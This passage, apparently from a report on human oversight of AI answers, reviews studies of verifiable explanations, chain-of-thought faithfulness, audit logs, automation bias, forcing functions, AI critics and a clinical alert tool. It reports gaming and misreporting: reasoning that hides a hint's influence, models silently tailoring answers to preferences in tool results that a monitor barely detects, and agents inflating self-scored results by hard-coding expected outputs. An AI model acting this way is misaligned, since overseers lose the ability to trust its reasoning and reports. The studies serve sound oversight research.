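According to the abstract, chains of thought increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but in these results the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of at least 10 points, so the apparent advantage of seeing both sides could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that no format gave much protection against wrong answers, since people accepted about half of them in every group.

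*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which could reconcile these results. In the paper's main example, a user must decide whether an AI system is right that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, she must trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system highlights a path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

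Whether an explanation lets a user check an answer depends on the question. If she wants to know which of a maze's three exits is closest, a path to one exit isn't enough, because she would still have to find paths to the other two. A check can also show that an explanation is wrong without showing that the answer is wrong. If a highlighted path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a way through.

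Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three did, but people in those experiments also achieved synergy when they saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. The pattern may be less consistent than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published.

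The condition can also be put in terms of time. Let *s* be the time it takes to solve a case from scratch, *c* the time it takes to check an answer with its explanation, and *a* the AI's accuracy. A reviewer who checks every answer and solves the cases that fail spends c + (1 − a)s per case on average, which is less than *s* only if

$$c < a\,s$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a person takes ten minutes to solve a case, checking the AI's answer saves time on average only if it takes less than eight minutes. If the check is also reliable, even a weak AI improves accuracy. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. She keeps its right answers and solves the rest herself, so the pair is right on 82% of cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

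A radiologist can check the scan for a feature that the reasoning mentions, but most high school graduates can't check a long physics derivation. The people in the CSIRO experiment who accepted most of the wrong answers also had nothing to check the AI's explanation against. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the explanations extracted relevant evidence and described how it contributed to the verdict. These explanations did not increase over-reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation.

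The radiology trial fits this account only loosely, because the reasoning did not reduce the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors followed. Designers can still apply the condition. Each step of an explanation should point to something the reviewer can inspect, such as a place on the scan or a line in the patient's record, and a timed pilot study can show whether checking the steps is faster than working out the answer.

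### Testing whether the stated reasoning is faithful

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for judging a single answer. If an AI guesses that a maze has a way through and draws a valid path afterwards, the path still proves the answer right. Faithfulness matters more when an organisation wants to predict how a system will behave on other cases, or to find out whether something improper influenced it. A hospital might want to know whether a patient's insurance affected the treatment a model recommended.

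Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test with six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some switches may have been unrelated to the hint, since a model can change its answer for no apparent reason. Counting them would make the reasoning look less faithful than it is.

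A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, whose method Young adapted, found much lower rates of acknowledging hints, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are more faithful. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for what counted as acknowledging them. The choice of judge also affects the score. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while a second method that combined keywords with three other models gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A developer who quotes a single faithfulness score should therefore also describe the hints and the judge.

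Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Models also often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer, so a reviewer who sees only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

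In practice, a document that a model opens while it works may also bias it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's preferences. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a summary that stated the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it.

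All 15 models were less likely to say they were tailoring an answer to a preference when the text came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They were also less likely to say so when they had to infer the preference. The share of answers that followed the preference without saying so was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools. An instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four.

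A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, was only moderately good at detecting this tailoring from the transcript, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.73. Access to the chain of thought improved its AUROC by at most 0.02 over the context and answer alone. An assistant that reads a lawyer's emails before assessing her case could therefore lean towards her view, and neither she nor a monitoring model could rely on the reasoning to reveal this.

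A hint may bias a model's reasoning without producing any single bad step, so a reviewer could approve every step and still accept a biased conclusion. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes unfaithful reasoning as "nudged" because the hint biases many small choices and its effect usually builds up gradually. For instance, models wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30% less often when they had a hint.

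A more direct way to find out what influenced an answer is to change the suspected cause and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments for ordinary user conversations. In one, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma's answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. The investigating model proposed that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. A hospital worried that insurance status affects a model's recommendations could similarly change that status in a sample of past cases and see whether the recommendations change, without relying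 on the model's own explanation.

Such tests on realistic cases also help check planted-hint results. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method gained 35 percentage points in a planted-hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues also gave a model three tools for reading another model's internal activations, and none improved its predictions of what such edits would do.

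### An audit record from an X-ray laboratory

Software can record each action as it happens, so a log doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own behaviour. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete log. At a laboratory in New York that produces intense X-rays, one scientist directed a team of AI agents that mapped films of tiny crystals. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A lead agent passed on the scientist's instructions, and other agents operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. The work took more than 50 hours over three sessions.

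The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents, along with the old and new text, time and author of each edit the agents made with their editing tools. Other files recorded the position of each measurement, the values extracted from it, and the versions of the software and the model. The model's reasoning-effort setting is missing for the first session.

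Afterwards, Claude Opus 5.5 read the messages and traced each correction to whoever had introduced the error and whoever had first caught it. A link counted only if at least two of three separate checks by the model agreed. A human annotator confirmed 62% to 86% of the chains in different samples, and two OpenAI models confirmed 79% to 94%, so the counts below, which are totals for all three sessions, are approximate.

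| | Errors introduced | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Team lead | 190 | 176 |
| Other agents | 145 | 159 |
| Not identified | 36 | 0 |
| **Total** | **392** | **392** |

The team lead introduced the most errors and caught the most, including 88 of its own. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught about one error in seven. The scientist's own errors were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten, and agents usually caught them.

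People and agents tended to find different kinds of errors. Agents found many by reading code and logs, while the scientist often noticed that a result looked physically wrong. In the third session, the agents had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the team lead confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid, so the setting had never taken effect. The agent that chose the positions corrected the program.

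The audit can't show what share of all errors the team caught, because errors nobody noticed aren't recorded as errors. It also covers only one scientist at one instrument. But designers can still use it. If people catch errors mainly by looking at plots, for example, the system should produce plots early and often.

Final results alone are a poor basis for such an audit. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which failures in automated research were often hard to detect from the finished paper, and full traces and code made auditing much more effective. They also cite Seungone Kim and colleagues, who found that most papers by AI agents on open research problems reported results that could not be traced to the agents' logs.

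A clinic or law firm could keep a simpler log. For each answer, the log would need to include the question, the instructions to the model, the model's version and settings, the retrieved passages with their edition or date, the output, and the reviewer's decision. The clinic or firm should save the output itself because the same model can give a different answer on a second run and providers withdraw old versions. Reviewers should also note their reasons when they make a decision. Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the reasons for decisions from microscope records and could not fully recover them.

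### Reasoning that a machine can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer or every step of the reasoning behind it. Running the code is an easy way to test Gemma's claim that randomNum(10, 2) never returns more than 9. The function returns each whole number from 2 to 11 equally often, so each run has a 20% chance of returning 10 or 11, which would disprove the claim. The chance that 30 runs all return 9 or less is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800.

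An executable test like this covers only the runs and inputs that somebody tries. A formal proof covers all of them. If *r* is the random number, then

$$0 \le r < 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le \lfloor 10r \rfloor \le 9 \;\Rightarrow\; 2 \le \lfloor 10r \rfloor + 2 \le 11$$

A program such as Lean can check a proof like this if a person or a model writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or whether it reflects how the model found the answer. As with the maze, checking the proof is quick even if finding it is very hard.

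Neither the test nor the proof shows that the function does what its author wanted. Someone who names two parameters "max" and "min" probably wants numbers from 2 to 10, but this function sometimes returns 11. A test that expects values from 2 to 11 will pass, and the proof above is correct, yet the program probably has a bug. A person has to compare the formal statement with the purpose of the code to find it.

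This gap is why Khaitan and colleagues excluded two AI proofs that Lean had accepted. It also appeared in the X-ray laboratory, where the team lead accurately checked the minimum distance setting, but the scientist cared about the actual distances between measured points. An automatic test of those distances would have caught the error.

People can often make this comparison because a formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof. A reviewer can try the statement on simple examples with known answers. She can also ask a colleague who hasn't seen the original request to restate the formal statement in plain language, then compare that version with the request. With executable tests, it helps if someone other than the agent writes them and keeps some hidden from it. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which agents that scored their own results inflated them,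 for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the code.

A program can check whether a patient's recorded risk factors and week of pregnancy meet the guideline's criteria for aspirin, and whether the dose matches, but it can't prove that she should take it. These checks would give the doctor more time to judge whether the record is accurate and whether the guideline suits this patient. The X-ray team divided its work in a similar way, with established scientific software doing the calculations and the agents deciding which ones to run.

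## Getting reviewers to catch AI errors

Automatic checks still leave many judgements to a reviewer, and in experiments even experts often accept wrong advice. Several remedies make this less common, but they take time and can also lead people to reject correct advice.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. There was no AI, and the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. All ten suggestions in a training set were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

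| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results include no readings without a suggestion, so the gaps don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Each gap probably combines a gain in accuracy from right suggestions with a loss from wrong ones. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. The 30% error rate was far higher than that of AI systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

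In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience protected readers less in the mammography experiment, but both experiments had so few expert readers that the results may not conflict. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

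An AI can also mislead people by marking nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British readers examined 60 breast screenings. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The set contained unusually many AI errors, so the drop may be larger or smaller in a clinic. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Teaching reviewers to distrust AI in particular may therefore address only part of the problem.

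Some of these errors reach patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

### Trained physicians and a chatbot's errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI. In summer 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

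| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases with unmodified advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in reasoning score on those cases was about 28 points. Part of that loss comes from missing good advice, since the comparison group had ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. The trial therefore can't show whether the physicians would have done better without any AI. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk on this work from the Saudi university KAUST, wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted.

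### Checking in everyday conversations

Outside experiments, people rarely know that an answer may contain a planted error. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity wrote to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible objection.

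This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that people verified. A user who looked up a claim elsewhere and found it correct would probably count as accepting it. "Are you sure?" counts as a check even though it goes back to the same model, and such questions can lead models to abandon correct answers. The sample also includes only conversations that people shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. Biswas and Lin didn't assess which answers were wrong, so their figures don't show whether the answers users questioned were the wrong ones.

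Scrutiny varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had a scrutiny rate of about 71% or higher. Conversations about technical help were more likely to be in this group (14.0%) than those about writing (5.2%), perhaps because users can see that a program won't run without checking the answer. Users also had little to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, although the records may have lost some links.

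A customer may be even less inclined to question a chatbot on a company's own website. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on such advisers and finds few direct studies of how customers handle their errors. It cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. A tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. In a related experiment, members of the public used strong language models to identify medical conditions and decide what care to seek. They did no better than people using their usual resources, although the models did well on their own.

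Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that most studies run together: whether a person doubts an answer, whether she checks it, and whether she still relies on it. As a rough guide, the share of errors that a reviewer catches by checking is

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{doubt}) \times P(\text{error found} \mid \text{doubt}) \times P(\text{answer changed} \mid \text{error found})$$

Suppose a reviewer doubts half of the AI's wrong answers, finds the error in 60% of those, and corrects 90% of the errors she finds. She then corrects 27% of the wrong answers. A warning that made her doubt every wrong answer would raise this only to 54%, and it would probably make her doubt many right answers too. If she lacks the sources or skills to find errors, the designer should address that first.

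### Making people think before they see the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three. In the first, people recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change theirs. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, which gave them time to form their own. In the third, the AI's answer stayed hidden until they clicked a button.

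The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the comparison groups, some people had no AI and others saw its advice and explanation immediately. One version of the immediate advice also showed a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The table covers only the choice of the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

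| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference. It must therefore have had little effect, or a negative one, when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, one can estimate how often people chose correctly on the rest:

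$$\text{immediate: } \frac{0.56-0.25\times 0.08}{0.75}=0.72 \qquad \text{forcing: } \frac{0.57-0.25\times 0.27}{0.75}=0.67$$

So forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and may have lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 79% of the time. The next table applies these figures to the earlier deferral example, in which the AI was confident about 800 cases and unsure about 200.

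| | All 1,000 cases | 800 confident | 200 unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers | 76 | 16 | 60 |
| Extra right decisions when the AI is wrong | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Right decisions lost when the AI is right | 46 | 39 | 7 |
| Net change | −32 | −36 | +4 |
| Waiting time at 30 seconds each | 8.3 hours | 6.7 hours | 1.7 hours |

The loss of 5 points is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. Even if the true loss is zero, waiting adds about nine minutes per extra right decision on the unsure cases and more than two hours on the confident ones. Either way, forcing makes sense only where the AI is often wrong. Professionals may respond differently from people judging meals, so an organisation should measure both effects on its own cases before choosing a cut-off.

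The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a designer can choose among them by how much time and effort they take. Recording an answer first requires the reviewer to make a full judgement unaided. A fixed delay suits slow work better than fast work. With a 30-second wait, the German radiologists would have taken almost three times as long over the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. Hiding the advice behind a button takes the least time and effort, but a hurried reviewer can click at once.

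People who answer first may also cling to their answers, as clinicians did in the four studies without synergy that Campagner and colleagues examined. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) likewise found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. However, recording first answers lets the organisation see later which mistakes the advice caused and which it prevented.

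Forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Asking for a reason

A system can also show reviewers a question before they accept its output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 British and American adults. For each of five writing tasks, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had already produced. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

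One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. Another answered a "what if" question, choosing the most critical step and considering what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. No kind of question significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no question, although the abstract says that the question about assumptions reduced it most effectively. The group asked only about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, but after correction for multiple comparisons, it differed significantly only from the "what if" group, which accepted the most.

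The paper's two analyses also disagree. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, it gave the least accurate. In the model, people also judged flawed plans more accurately than sound ones, which is the reverse of the raw figures. One of the analyses may have coded the outcome backwards, so it's hard to conclude from this experiment which question works best.

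An organisation could instead require a written reason for each acceptance. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, who recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. Having to give a reason might prompt a clinician to look for one, and the record would help anyone who later investigates a mistake. But this is professional advice unsupported by a trial, and Bainbridge's plant operators could fill in a log without noticing what they wrote. A reviewer under pressure may type "agree" every time. She could instead be asked to select the sentence in the source that supports the claim, which would be harder to do without looking at the source.

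### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

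The table gives their estimates of synergy as Hedges' g, with 95% credible intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback was associated with a gain of 0.60 (95% credible interval 0 to 0.94) when explanations were provided, but made no clear difference without them. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. For instance, a reviewer might discover that the AI is usually wrong when its explanation mentions a certain feature of an image.

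The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had easier or more learnable tasks. But most studies reported only averages over whole sessions, which would hide some of the learning. The results justify an experiment on feedback, and they fit the quiz players' growing success at choosing between their two AI systems.

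Feedback can also lead people to use an AI less in general. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 respectively. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as they had just seen, and had cared only about average winnings, they would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids fell by much less than this, perhaps partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

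The main difficulty in giving reviewers feedback is obtaining the right answers. A programmer can run the code within minutes, while a screening clinic may wait two years for a missed cancer to appear. When outcomes take that long, reviewers could practise on past cases with known answers.

### Training and warnings

The trial in Pakistan shows that training failed to prevent over-reliance. It doesn't show that training has no effect, as is sometimes claimed, because all 44 physicians were trained and we can't tell how much worse untrained physicians would have done. According to KAUST's announcement, a structured AI-literacy intervention raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial. Both results could be true, since physicians may benefit greatly from AI that is usually right and still accept its errors.

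General warnings are easy to add but seem to achieve little. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They found more promising evidence for describing where a particular system tends to fail. In work by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions improved people's detection of errors and their reliance on the AI across three kinds of task.

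Reviewers of the guideline system that produced the aspirin recommendation would therefore benefit from training on its typical errors. They could learn that the quotation often omits a detail that is in the guideline, and that a recommendation needs closer checking when it sounds stronger than its quotation. The organisation would have to collect real errors to write this training, and revise it whenever a new version of the model makes different kinds of errors.

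### A second model as critic

A critic is a model that points out possible errors in another model's answer. It can direct a reviewer to a specific problem, which may be quicker to check than the whole answer. In the X-ray laboratory, the AI agents caught 335 of the 392 recorded errors, but there was no comparison group without agents checking each other's work.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on what text the critic can check. Based on Zhang and colleagues' results, a critic that compared each of claude-opus-5's claims only with its quotation would flag an estimated 414 claims. The guidelines supported 316 of these, so about three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms for a reviewer who wants to know whether the guideline supports the claim. A critic that searched the guideline first would flag only the other 98.

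A critic's usefulness also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 160 justified flags and 80 false ones. If only 20 are wrong, it raises 16 justified flags and 98 false ones, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop reading the flags. She may also believe a false flag and change a right answer to a wrong one, which makes it harder to meet the condition for review to add accuracy.

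The critic may also make the same mistakes as the first model. Suppose the first model makes 50 errors, and half are of a kind the critic shares. If the critic catches 80% of the other errors but only 20% of the shared ones, it misses 25 errors, 20 of which are shared. If the reviewer treats the lack of a flag as approval, as the breast-screening readers may have done with unmarked images, she could catch fewer of these shared errors than she would without a critic.

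A test with planted errors, such as Qazi and colleagues' test of colour-coded confidence ratings with physicians, can miss errors that an AI critic shares with the model it checks. Using a critic from another company may reduce this overlap, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Access to something outside both models, such as the original source or a program that runs the code, is a better safeguard. Before paying for a critic, an organisation should compare how reviewers perform with and without it on both right and wrong answers from the organisation's own model.

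### Time, caseload and patience

Checking times vary widely between tasks. The table combines results from several studies, most of them described earlier. The physicians' times come from the trial by Goh and colleagues, as reported in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Radiologist reads a mammogram that the AI has tagged as normal | 16 seconds (median) |
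| Layperson judges an extracted fact with an AI explanation | 25 seconds per correct judgement |
| The same, with three paragraphs from the article | 33 seconds |
| The same, with the full article | 46 seconds |
| Layperson fact-checks a sentence | About 2.4 minutes |
| Physician works through a written case with an LLM | 8.7 minutes |
| The same, without an LLM | 9.4 minutes |

Access to the model didn't clearly save the physicians time, because the difference between their times could be due to chance. People accepted the most wrong answers when they used the quickest method of judging an extracted fact. An organisation that rewards reviewers for speed could therefore push them towards the least reliable method.

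These times limit how many answers a reviewer can reasonably be assigned. At 2.4 minutes a sentence, a 20-sentence answer takes 48 minutes to check in full, so a reviewer could check at most ten in an eight-hour day. If she is assigned 40, she has 36 seconds per sentence and will have to skip most of the checks or do them badly. Sánchez cites evidence that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. That evidence supports a limit but doesn't show where to set it, and a limit means hiring more reviewers or releasing fewer answers. Reviewers could instead check fewer sentences and choose them better, for example from a ranked list of doubtful passages.

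Reviewers may also resist remedies that work. In the experiment with meals, when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. They rated forcing functions as more complex than immediate advice. Forcing functions reduced how often the people who most enjoy effortful thinking followed wrong advice, from 77% to 57%, but these people also liked the forced designs less. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. One participant interviewed for the study by Ghosh and colleagues said the "what if" question had interrupted their thought process.

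Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying, even when it led them to worse decisions. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction may therefore remove a safeguard that works.

Buçinca and colleagues expect people to resist forcing functions in practice, but their sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show whether a radiologist would click through the same prompt after a month or get used to it. They propose using the strictest designs only in the few cases where those designs are likely to improve the decision. This would reduce both annoyance and time, but it would require a confidence score good enough to pick those cases, because an error the AI made with high confidence would pass without interruption.

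## Using the AI to check the person's work

### Swapping the roles

A reviewer who sees an AI's answer first has to resist it when it is wrong. A designer can avoid part of this problem by having the person decide first and the AI then read the record, interrupting only when it finds a possible error. The safety net in the German mammography study worked this way, alerting radiologists only after they had judged an image normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

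Having the AI check a person's work after she has done it may limit automation bias because she has already formed a judgement and usually sees no AI answer to adopt. If the AI misses an error, the result should be no worse than her unaided decision, unless expecting a warning has made her careless.

This arrangement has weaknesses. People who decide first often keep their answers even when the AI correctly disagrees. False alarms take time and can lead people to change correct decisions. People who see too many may start ignoring all alerts (alert fatigue). The AI also depends on what the person has written down. If a clinician doesn't notice or record that a child is breathing fast, the AI can't take it into account.

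Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong. Let *s* be the share of wrong decisions that trigger an alert, and *u* the share of those alerts that lead to a correction. Let *w* be the share of right decisions that trigger an alert, and *v* the share of those alerts that lead the person to spoil a right decision. The net share of decisions that improve is

$$e\,s\,u - (1-e)\,w\,v$$

Suppose a clinician makes 1,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. The AI flags 120 of the wrong ones and 80 of the right ones. If she corrects half of the flagged errors and wrongly changes a tenth of the flagged right decisions, she fixes 60 decisions and spoils 8. On a more sensitive setting, the AI might flag 160 wrong decisions and 320 right ones. Suppose the extra alerts tire her so much that she corrects only a fifth of the flagged errors, while still wrongly changing a tenth of the flagged right decisions.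 She then fixes 32 and spoils 32, so the AI brings no net benefit even though it detects more errors.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the care comes from clinical officers, who train for three years and treat a wide range of illnesses, often without a senior colleague to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe Penda's tool, AI Consult, which checks the officers' work as follows:

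1. The clinician fills in part of the electronic record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines.
2. When she moves on to another field, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and include examples of each level of concern.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
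4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. She changes the record or leaves it as it is. If she changes it, the check runs again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a clinician who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert was possible only because someone had recorded the boy's heart rate.

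Penda took several attempts to get the timing of alerts right. It considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to go back on it. Penda also relaxed the rule for missing details of the patient's history because it produced too many alerts, but missing vital signs still trigger a red alert. Penda later added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

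An earlier version ran only when a clinician clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when that version was in use. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first draft. Deciding first therefore doesn't prevent people from accepting bad advice.

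### The 2025 quality-improvement study

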